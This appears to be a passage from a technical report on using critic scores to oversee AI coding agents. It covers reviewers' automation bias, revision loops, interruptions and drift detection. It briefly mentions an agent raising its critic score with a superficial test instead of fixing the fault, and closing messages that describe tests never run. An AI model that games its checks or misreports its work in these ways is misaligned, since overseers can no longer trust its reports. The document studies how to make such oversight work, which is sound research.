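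Oversight probably works best when developers see their own session scores and managers see only group results. Developers who expect a manager to see every low score may avoid difficult tasks or hesitate to correct the agent. With only group results, a manager can't spot one person who needs help, but that person can still ask for it and share the session.

### When there is no score

A session can lack a score for reasons unrelated to its quality. In OpenHands, the user may have left the critic off, started the conversation before enabling it or chosen a third-party agent that doesn't support it. Greptile skips drafts and any branches a team excludes. DX leaves a session unscored if the transcript is unreadable, has too little evidence or has an unsupported length. It warns customers not to treat missing scores as low or high.

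Leaving these unscored sessions out of an average can still distort it, because they may differ from the rest. Suppose a team has 100 sessions, and the 80 with scores average 4.0. DX's team table would show 4.0 beside a count of 100, because the count includes unscored sessions. If the missing 20 were long, troubled sessions that would have averaged 2.5, the true average would be 3.7. Counting each of them as a 1 would give 3.4, which is too low. A better display would be "4.0, from 80 of 100 sessions", with the reasons for the missing scores. For a single session, the product should show the reason in place of the missing score, so that the user doesn't take a blank to mean that the session had no problems.

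## How people's checking changes when they see a score

A score improves oversight only if people catch more errors with it than without it. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing users a critic's scores on completed agent sessions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of the effects of AI-written pull requests on reviewers, including automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research largely doesn't explain how reviewers decide that an AI-written pull request is trustworthy enough to approve.

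The evidence is therefore indirect, coming from people who solved puzzles, checked facts, reviewed small code changes or verified a web agent's answers. The main risk is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or judgement when it is wrong. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers were often worried that overreliance would make reviews shallower. Developers suggested ways to address the other serious problems of AI review, but not this one.

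### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles and wrong on the other ten.

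Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, but by only 2 points where it didn't. This isn't proof that well-calibrated scores make people better at using AI, because Fregosi and colleagues defined calibration separately for each puzzle. They called a label calibrated if high confidence came with a right answer or low confidence with a wrong one, which happened on eight puzzles. On seven, the reverse was true, and the other five had medium confidence.

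Even a perfectly calibrated critic gives 80% to some sessions that fail, and the puzzle study's definition counts each of those scores as miscalibrated. On the eight matched puzzles, the label in effect revealed whether the advice was right, so part of the 20-point gain comes from information unavailable to any real critic. In the ten-session example, the scores correctly suggest success or failure for seven sessions (four successes at 80% and three failures at 40%). For the OpenHands critic, the earlier estimate implies that the scores do so for 62 segments out of 100.

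Fregosi and colleagues found that people follow confidence labels even when the labels are nearly worthless. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right. The study measured automation bias as an odds ratio that compares giving up a right answer for wrong advice with keeping the right answer. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it.

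Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Asking users whether they like a score is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

No group saw the advice without labels, so we can't tell from the study whether labels are better than plain advice. Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the gap between 20 points and 2 may come from differences between the puzzles.

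### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

A larger study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested which parts of an AI's judgement help people and which mislead them. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict with a confidence percentage. One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the checker's output.

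Jain and colleagues concentrated on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. These are some of the results, compared with raters who had no help:

| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
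| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, confidence, quotations and reasoning | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The verdict with a confidence percentage is the closest to a session score. It misled raters when the checker was wrong, even though the percentages on those sentences were low. Evidently, stating the doubt beside a verdict doesn't stop people from following it. A session score of 60% may have a similar effect, because it implies both that the work is probably fine and that there is a lot of doubt.

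Of the nine displays, only quotations with search results significantly raised overall accuracy. A likely reason is that a quotation can still be true and relevant when the checker draws the wrong conclusion from it.

This benefit may not last. By a later round, raters from the same pool were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence now reduced overall accuracy. Developers who review agents' work every day are probably more like the practised raters.

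*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that shares a researcher with that study. It used questions on subjects from science to deceptive behaviour, including 122 on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. On those 122, showing people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People therefore benefited mainly from adopting the model's right answers, and there is little sign that they got better at catching its wrong ones.

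Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into subtasks, but this didn't help at all on the questions about deception. The model created subtasks about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A critic's issue labels could fail in the same way if none of them covers the real problem.

Explanations can increase people's trust as well as inform them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI-generated answers. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI, and people who saw them were worse at detecting its errors. Passages retrieved from the source reduced reliance, but people then tended to trust the AI too little.

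The closest test with code is by Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine small changes to Python programs. Participants agreed with the AI 67% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 89% when they also saw review comments, and 77% when they saw the comments plus explanations attached to particular lines.

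Every recommendation matched what the project had done with the change, so agreeing with the AI was always counted as correct. The study therefore can't show whether comments would have helped people reject bad advice or made that advice more convincing. The drop from 89% to 77% may be chance, but all the participants' remarks that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the reviews with line-by-line explanations. One person noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its verdict and overrode the verdict. This counted as a mistake in the study, but the same habit would be useful when the AI is wrong.

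For a coding session, a product could show evidence instead of a verdict by reporting facts that the user can check. In the online shop, it could tell the developer that no test places an order late in the evening, and that the same time-zone conversion appears in an invoice file the agent never opened. The developer would learn neither fact from a score of 46%. A label such as "insufficient testing: 82%" is also a verdict, though a narrower one. Software could extract much of this evidence from the session record, which lists the files the agent opened and the tests it ran.

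### Checking an agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They first watched 12 people use it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

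The researchers then tried different summaries of finished work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so this comparison is rough. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

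For the final study, the researchers put a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross beside each requirement. These marks are probably the nearest thing in published experiments to a critic's score on a finished session. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, it got a green tick. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the ordinary record. The counts in this table follow from the study's published averages:

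| | Ordinary record | With marks and links to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because participants accepted two more correct answers. They caught errors faster but didn't catch more of them. They also felt surer when they had missed an error, which is a problem because people who feel sure have little reason to check again. The study had only 12 participants, so the true increase in confidence could be very small or much larger than measured. The interface also changed in several ways at once, so the ticks may not have caused these effects.

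Showing evidence without a score can have a similar effect. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that shows users the web pages an agent relied on, with the relevant parts highlighted. In a test with 14 people, the average time for tasks they got right fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and their confidence over all tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

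Users might protect themselves by noticing when a score is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this by having experts check an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Even careful users could therefore miss a session score that is moderately too high.

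### When a score directs attention and when it replaces it

Users who see scores can be led to check a low-scoring session that needs it and to skip a high-scoring one. Automated reviews can shift people's attention in a similar way within a single piece of code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs with planted defects. The developers started with a GPT-4 review for some programs and from scratch for others.

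The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 when they reviewed without GPT-4's help. GPT-4 had found an average of 42% of the planted defects. It missed, for example, a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Developers typically reported half of the planted defects whether or not they had GPT-4's help, and the help saved them no time.

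Today's models would find more of these defects, but people would still search more narrowly and have a harder time noticing what the model missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. The same delay could work for a session score, but users then couldn't use the score to choose which sessions to read.

Advice can also remove the doubt that makes people check. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. This happened even when they hadn't asked for the advice. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect but didn't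 remove it. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a change works has a good reason to open the files, and a high score could remove that reason without adding any facts about the change.

Whether a score helps overall depends on how the user reacts and on which failures get low scores. Let s be the share of failures with low scores. Let g be the increase in the user's chance of catching such a failure, and l the decrease in the chance of catching a failure with a high score. The change in the share of failures caught is

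s × g − (1 − s) × l

Suppose users catch 55% of failures without a score, which is about the rate in the Magentic-UI test. With a score, they catch 70% of the failures that have low scores but only 35% of those with high scores:

| Critic | Failures with low scores | Caught without a score | Caught with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-session example | 3 of 4 | 55% | 61% |
| OpenHands, by the earlier estimate | 15 of 46 | 55% | 46% |

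The same behaviour improves oversight with one critic and worsens it with the other. At these rates, a score helps only if at least 57% of failures get low scores. The 70% and 35% are invented, because nobody has measured how session scores change people's checking. The real effects could be smaller, and users could use the time they save on high-scoring sessions to read the others more carefully.

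The score may also be least informative when the user most needs it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied expert quiz players who competed with AI teammates. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. But when a player and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted whether it was right little better than chance. A developer who suspects a fault in a high-scoring session is in a similar position, and has reason to trust the score less than its overall accuracy suggests.

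### Showing scores only on doubtful sessions

If high scores discourage checking, a product could hide them and flag only the doubtful sessions. Users would still get the warnings but would see nothing on the screen marking the other sessions as safe.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) gives some support for this idea. People classified images that a model had passed on to them because it was unsure. Those who were told this but not shown the model's guess were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for people who were told nothing about the model. The researchers suggest that people who were told expected difficult images and concentrated harder. However, the experiment included only images that the model had passed on, so it can't show whether people become less careful with the rest.

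Users would soon learn that a session without a flag has a high score, and the missing flag could then reassure them as much as a green mark. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a different arrangement but raises a similar concern. Clinicians saw an AI's diagnostic predictions except where these were likely to be wrong. Hiding the doubtful predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. Perhaps some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide, which is impossible in a real product.

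The bigger objection is that many failures are never flagged. This happened even with a good checker in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. They accepted the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident and had people check the other 280, with quotations to help. Having people check the doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. But the published percentages imply that about 168 errors remained, about 125 of them in sentences that no person had checked.

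The general reason, according to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), is that a model can be confident and wrong, so measures of its uncertainty can't reveal every failure. A weaker critic misses far more of them. By the earlier estimate, the OpenHands critic would leave two thirds of failures unflagged.

A product can reduce this risk by stating how often unflagged work fails. In the OpenHands estimate, 31 of the 78 unflagged segments failed, so the product could say "about four in ten unflagged changes need more work". It should also select some unflagged sessions at random for a full check, because users would tend to pick sessions that already looked odd. Reading eight of those 78 carefully would turn up about three failures, and the results would show whether the rate was changing. Showing flags without these checks makes sense only if the critic gives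 low scores to nearly all serious failures.

### The missing experiment

In a direct test, developers who already use coding agents would each review 20 finished sessions. They would have about half the time needed to read everything carefully, because a score is mainly useful when people can't check everything. For each session, they would see the request, the change, the agent's closing message and the full record. They would then merge the change, send it back or answer "not sure", with a bonus for right decisions and a penalty for wrong ones.

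Researchers would assign the developers at random to four groups:

| Group | What appears beside each session |
|---|---|
| No score | Nothing |
| Score | 80% or 40% |
| Evidence | Facts from the record, such as files the agent never opened, with no verdict |
| Flag | A warning on the 40% sessions only |

A fifth group could record a decision before seeing the score and then have a chance to revise it, which would test the delay that Tufano and colleagues suggest.

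Each developer would get 12 sound sessions and 8 flawed ones. The researchers should prepare a sound and a flawed version of every change, so that the flawed sessions don't involve harder tasks. The flaws should resemble real ones, such as a bug fixed in one place but not another, a misread request, a discarded error message or a closing message that describes tests the agent never ran. Both versions must pass the existing tests, and two experienced reviewers should confirm the flaws. In the evidence group, the researchers should show as many facts beside sound sessions as beside flawed ones, or developers could tell them apart by the length of the list.

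The scores can follow the ten-session example, with twice as many sessions. Ten sessions, two of them flawed, get a score of 80%, and another ten, six of them flawed, get 40%. The scores are then calibrated in the normal sense, unlike the labels in the puzzle study, because each score matches the percentage of sessions without flaws. Some developers should see each flawed change with a score of 80%, and others should see it with 40%, so that any difference in checking comes from the score. Among flawed sessions, real critics probably give the highest scores to those with the subtlest flaws, so a later experiment should use a critic's actual scores.

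The main measure would be how often developers catch the flawed sessions scored at 80%, compared with the no-score group's rate on the same sessions. A catch should require an accurate description of the flaw, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would be credited with catching every flaw. The researchers should also record catches among the sessions scored at 40%, how often developers send back sound changes, time spent, files opened and confidence after each decision. Agreement with the score would be a poor measure because it rises when people follow the score, whether the score is right or wrong.

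The number of flawed sessions needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates without and with a score. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the score reduces the catch rate from 55% to 40%, n is 170. Each developer reviews two flawed sessions scored at 80%, and one person's results tend to be alike. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by a fifth to 204 sessions, or 102 developers per group. The four groups would need 408 developers, though a study with only the first two could manage with 204. A drop of 20 points would take 57 developers per group, and a drop of 10 points would take 234.

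The researchers should repeat the test after the developers have used the display in their own work for a month or two, since practice changed which displays helped in the fact-checking study. The results would give estimates of g and l for the formula above. A team could then measure s by checking what share of the known failures in its own sessions got low scores, and work out whether its developers would catch more failures or fewer if they saw the score.

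## Acting on a low score: revise, retry or stop

A system can send low-scoring work back to the agent before anyone reads it. This helps only if the agent fixes bad work more often than it spoils good work, which depends on both the critic's accuracy and how the agent responds to a low score.

### The OpenHands revision loop

OpenHands has a revision loop called iterative refinement, which is off by default. A score below 60%, or any single issue with a probability above 75%, sends the agent back to work. The agent receives a message that the task "appears incomplete", along with the round number, any detected issues and their probabilities, and a request to list what works and what needs fixing. The critic then scores the new version to determine whether the agent gets another round. The limit is normally three rounds, but users can set it anywhere from one to ten.

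In the online shop, the first score of 46% would have started this loop. The message would have included missing validation but not orders placed late in the evening, because the critic produces only labels and percentages. The agent could have raised its score by adding another test of the order list, without fixing the invoices. The developer got a better result by reading the change and asking for a specific test.

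OpenHands does not appear to have published a test of whether the loop improves the work. Its announcement of the critic suggests using the score to decide whether to continue, stop or refine, but it reports results only for choosing among attempts and for accepting one early.

The earlier estimate for the critic allows a rough prediction of the loop's effect. Out of 100 segments, 22 get a failing score, of which 15 are real failures and 7 are successes. If the agent repairs a share R of the failures and spoils a share D of the successes, the number of successes changes by 15R − 7D. With R at 30% and D at 10%, that is a gain of about four. The loop would reduce the number of successes only if D were more than about twice R.

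The 75% issue trigger makes this balance worse, because most issue labels are only weakly related to real outcomes. For example, o3 marked "did not follow instruction" on 40% of the test segments, but in real use the success rate of segments with that label was only about one percentage point lower. Suppose the issue trigger also sends back a quarter of the passing segments, whatever their quality. That adds about 12 successes and 8 failures, and the change becomes 23R − 19D. To break even, the agent then has to repair bad work at almost the same rate as it spoils good work.

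### Interrupting an agent during its work

Vasudev and colleagues showed that even an accurate critic can do a lot of harm. Their critic had an AUROC of 0.94 and interrupted three agents whenever it put the chance of failure above 60%. The interruption was either a rollback, which cancels the agent's last action and makes it choose again, or an appended warning, which leaves the action in place but adds a message that the critic predicts failure and a request to reconsider.

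The tasks were questions that combine several facts (HotPotQA), harder questions for a general assistant (GAIA) and the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. These are some of the success rates, with the critic's scores corrected by temperature scaling:

| Agent's model and tasks | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
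| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |

The best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, with warnings based on uncorrected scores. That is less than the four points the experiment could reliably detect. The losses for MiniMax were far too large to be due to chance.

In every spoiled HotPotQA run, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately identified the star of the television series *Roseanne* who is in the film *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, so the agent ran a search, which led to another interruption. The agent used all 18 of its steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

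The critic's accuracy made little difference. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the critic triggered them, and 49% when they came equally often but at random. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even if rollbacks had affected only runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained only 4 to 8 points.

### When an intervention pays off

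Let p be the share of runs that fail without any intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention recovers, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × (r + d) is greater than d, so the intervention helps when

p > d / (r + d)

If r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, the intervention raises the success rate only when more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. At a failure rate of 89%, the change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. At a failure rate of 40%, it is 0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56, a loss of about 29 points.

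Agents also react differently to the same critic. Vasudev and colleagues report these rates for HotPotQA and GAIA together:

| Agent's model | Failures recovered (r) | Successes spoiled (d) | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 38% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 74% |

These rates don't carry over reliably from one kind of task to another. GLM failed on about 66% of the GAIA questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 11 points, but GLM's success rate fell by 3 to 11 points, depending on the type of intervention. GAIA had only 30 questions, so chance could explain some of the gap, but a team still needs to measure the rates on its own work.

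Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, running each task with and without the intervention under matched conditions to estimate p, r and d. They recommend turning the intervention on only if p is safely above the break-even point.

A pilot of this size would detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but not a gain or loss of a few points. It also gives a poor estimate of d when most runs fail. At a failure rate of 89%, only five or six of the 50 tasks succeed without the intervention, and the estimate of d would be based only on those tasks.

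Chance can also distort these estimates, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time without any intervention. If an intervention does nothing and is tested on tasks that the agent solves half the time, half of the failures will appear to recover and half of the successes will appear to spoil, so r and d will both be about 0.5. If the team then moves to work where 80% of runs fail, the formula will predict a gain of 30 percentage points from this useless intervention. The team can avoid this error by also running the tasks a second time without the intervention, to measure how many outcomes change by chance.

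### Specific corrections instead of warnings

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of coding agents, found that interruptions helped. Its critic reads the run every few turns, and also when the agent repeats itself, hits errors or tries to finish. It usually lets the agent continue. Otherwise it writes a note about one problem, with the evidence, a correction and a way to tell when the problem is gone. The critic's model then checks the note in a separate call before the agent sees it.

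In one task, an agent had to improve the error message that the web browser qutebrowser shows when a program can't start. It attached the new message to the wrong type of error, so a missing program would still have produced the old message. The critic's note gave the correct error type and the test file to run. After one more correction, the agent solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without the critic.

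These are the success rates for an agent using Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the critic:

| Benchmark | No critic | Notes without the check | Notes with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but the other two gains are more convincing. If the four-point gain is real, the notes can't have caused many good runs to fail. Only about a quarter of runs failed without the critic, so even if the notes fixed 30% of those, they caused at most about 5% of the successful runs to fail.

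More detailed wording alone doesn't explain the difference from the earlier study. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Mei and colleagues used a much larger critic on longer tasks, and it had the option of giving no feedback. Their check on the notes clearly helped, since removing it eliminated about two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. Nobody has tested the remaining differences separately.

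Mei and colleagues still found a trade-off with stronger agents, which solved more of the tasks they had always failed but also failed more of those they had always solved, perhaps because they act on advice more readily. The OpenHands message is closer to the warnings than to these notes, because it gives the agent a percentage and a general label without evidence from the code.

### Keep the first version

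The OpenHands loop has an advantage over these interruptions because it normally starts after the agent has finished. When a critic interrupts a run, nobody can recover what the agent would have produced otherwise. A finished change can be saved, compared with the revision and restored if the revision is worse. Saving it also makes r and d easier to measure, because a reviewer can judge both versions from the same session.

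A loop that overwrites the first version loses this advantage. In the example code from OpenHands, every round runs in the same conversation and working folder, and the code doesn't save a copy between rounds. Users can keep the first version by committing it before they let the agent revise it.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, measured how much bad feedback can damage finished work. One agent wrote a test for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and another revised its change for up to five rounds until the test passed. If the test still failed after five rounds, the system submitted the latest version instead of the first. The repairing agent used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters:

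| Source of the tests | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No tests, first version submitted | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.3% |

A good test should fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. Only 22% of the Qwen model's tests did both, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Training the repairing agent raised its first-version success rate to 68.3%, but feedback from the poor tests still lowered it to 64.6%.

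*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports a milder result. An agent had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 GitHub issues, and the rate of improvement soon collapsed. The study calls the loop "wasteful rather than harmful". But the loop stopped as soon as a task's tests passed, so the agent could not spoil a solution that was already correct, as it could if a critic sent back good work.

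Keeping every version leaves the problem of choosing one. *RubricRefine* (2026), a method for agents that write code to call tools, has a model score each version from 1 to 10 and uses the highest-scoring version instead of the latest. This is safer than overwriting, but a worse version can still get the highest score. *CodeHOI* (2026) used a similar loop for code that builds 3D scenes of hands holding objects. With each of two models, revision fixed ten tasks but broke five, because the loop ranked its versions without access to the correct answers. A sensible default is to keep the first version unless a person or a trusted test confirms that the new one is better.

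### Choosing among complete attempts

Instead of revising, a user can run the task again in a fresh copy of the code and choose between the finished attempts. The new run can't damage the first attempt, although the user or critic may still pick the wrong one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of two attempts would have raised HotPotQA scores by 7 to 11 points, more than perfectly targeted rollbacks would have. Real critics produce smaller gains, and the extra runs cost money. The OpenHands critic raised scores by 2.6 to 3.9 points when it chose among four attempts by one model.

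OpenHands reports a much better result for a method called early stopping. The agent makes up to eight attempts, one after another, and the software accepts the first that scores above 50%. According to OpenHands, this beats random choice by 17.7 points and needs an average of 1.35 attempts instead of 8, or 83% fewer. But random choice needs only one attempt, because the user can take the first, so early stopping uses 35% more attempts than random choice.

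The 17.7-point gain is also hard to believe. Wang and colleagues say it covers only the 148 problems with mixed outcomes. A random choice solves 57.8% of these, so early stopping would have to solve 75.5% to gain 17.7 points. The same critic reached only 66.7% when it compared two attempts at every problem, and 73.8% with eight. Its passing scores were also nearly uninformative on SWE-bench, where about 70% of the runs it passed had succeeded, compared with about 69% of all runs.

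The number of attempts makes the result look even less likely. Each extra attempt follows a rejection, so an average of 1.35 attempts per problem means 35 rejections per 100 problems. A new attempt at one of these problems succeeds a little over half the time. To gain 17.7 successes from 35 rejections, almost all the rejected attempts would have to be failures, which is implausible for a critic with an AUROC of 0.62.

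The most likely explanation is a mismatched baseline. A random choice solves 73.1% of all 500 problems. If the early-stopping figure covers all 500 but the baseline covers only the 148, a critic with no skill would appear to gain 15.3 points. This would also explain why two critics that did much worse than random at choosing among eight attempts still show early-stopping gains of about 13 points. The real gain would then be 2.4 points, from 73.1% to 75.5%. Wang and colleagues don't confirm this, but until they clarify the baseline, users shouldn't expect a gain close to 17.7 points.

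### What to do with a low score

By the earlier estimate, about a third of the segments that get a failing score from the OpenHands critic are successes, so a user should look at the work before sending it back. Revision also needs a limit. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recommends a fixed number of review rounds, after which the work should either be supported by evidence or go to a person.

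Rerunning makes sense after a bad run, but seldom when the task is too hard for the agent. Advice doesn't solve that problem either. The weakest agent that Mei and colleagues tested solved none of the DeepSWE tasks, with or without a critic.

| What the user knows | Action | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the score is low | Inspect | Read the change and check any named issue against the code. If the work is sound, keep it and don't ask for another round. |
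| The work has a specific fault, but the approach is right | Revise | Save the current version. Describe the fault and the test that would show it is fixed, then compare both versions. |
| The agent took a wrong approach to a task it can usually do | Rerun | Start from a fresh copy with a clearer request. Keep the old attempt until the new one proves better. |
| Two revisions have failed, the agent rarely succeeds at such tasks, or a mistake would be very costly | Hand to a person | Pass on the request, the best version so far and a list of what the agent tried. |
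| The agent is doing damage, or the result is no longer worth the cost | Stop | End the session, undo any harmful changes and return to the last good version. |

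## Using scores to notice that an agent is getting worse

A low score on one session is a reason to look at that session, but a series of lower scores could mean that the agent has got worse. It can get worse within one long session, for example by losing track of earlier instructions, and be fine again in the next. It can also get worse over weeks because someone changed its model, instructions or tools, which affects new sessions too.

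### Falling scores within a session

The OpenHands critic gives a long session a series of scores, one for each finished request. When Wang announced the first version in 2025, the team was already exploring whether falling scores could help an agent correct course during a run.

Suppose the shop's developer makes three more requests in the same session, and the scores are 81%, 67% and 52%. The agent may have started to skip tests or repeat failed actions, and the developer can use the issue labels to decide what to check. But the scores may also have fallen because the requests became harder or because the developer complained. A complaint such as "the invoices are still wrong" comes before any of the new work in the critic's input, so the lower score may reflect only a problem the developer already knew about.

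A short series of scores can also fall by chance. Three unrelated scores come in falling order one time in six, so a user with a dozen three-segment sessions should expect about two falling series even if nothing is wrong. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's own estimates dropped about as far in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. To find how much scores normally fall, a team can average the critic's scores by segment number over sessions that turned out well, then treat only a steeper fall as a warning.

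An agent can get worse while its scores stay steady if the critic's input leaves out what the agent has forgotten. The OpenHands critic was trained with a 64,000-token limit, which is less than the length of two average segments. The version that OpenHands deploys accepts about six average segments, but its scores on such long inputs could change with length alone, or it could give little weight to the early part.

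OpenHands can also shorten a long conversation for the agent itself. By default, it keeps the first four events (usually system prompts) and the most recent ones, and replaces everything between them with a summary. Suppose the developer said in the second segment that old invoices must keep their printed dates. By the sixth segment, the agent may have access to this instruction only if the summary includes it. If the summary omits it and the critic receives the same shortened history, the critic can't detect that the agent broke the instruction.

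A team can test whether a critic uses an instruction given early in a long session. The team takes a saved session with such an instruction, makes a copy in which the agent breaks it at the end, and scores both. If the scores are about the same, the critic isn't using the instruction.

An agent's scores can also stay good while its code gets steadily harder to work with. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives coding agents long iterative tasks and measures the structure and wordiness of their code as well as running tests. It found that quality problems accumulate from one step to the next. *Dex Horthy* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes a failed experiment at the company HumanLayer that led Horthy to the same conclusion about agents working unattended. A critic that scores each request separately could pass every step of such a session, so someone has to review the whole change from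 time to time to catch this decline.

### How a ten-point fall looks through a critic

Suppose an update lowers an agent's true success rate from 70% to 60%. If a team knew the outcome of every session, the sample-size formula from the previous experiment design would give

n = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.10² ≈ 350

The team would need about 350 sessions from before the update and 350 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level.

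With only a critic's pass marks, the same fall is much harder to see. By the earlier estimate, the OpenHands critic passes 87% of successes and 68% of failures. If p is the true success rate, then

pass rate = 0.87p + 0.68(1 − p) = 0.68 + 0.19p

The pass rate drops from 81.3% before the update to 79.4% after it, so a ten-point fall in success shows up as a fall of only 1.9 points. The formula now requires about 6,900 sessions per period. A team with 200 sessions a week would need about eight months of sessions before the update and another eight months after it.

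| Fall in true success | Sessions per period, outcomes known | Sessions per period, pass marks only |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 90 | 1,800 |
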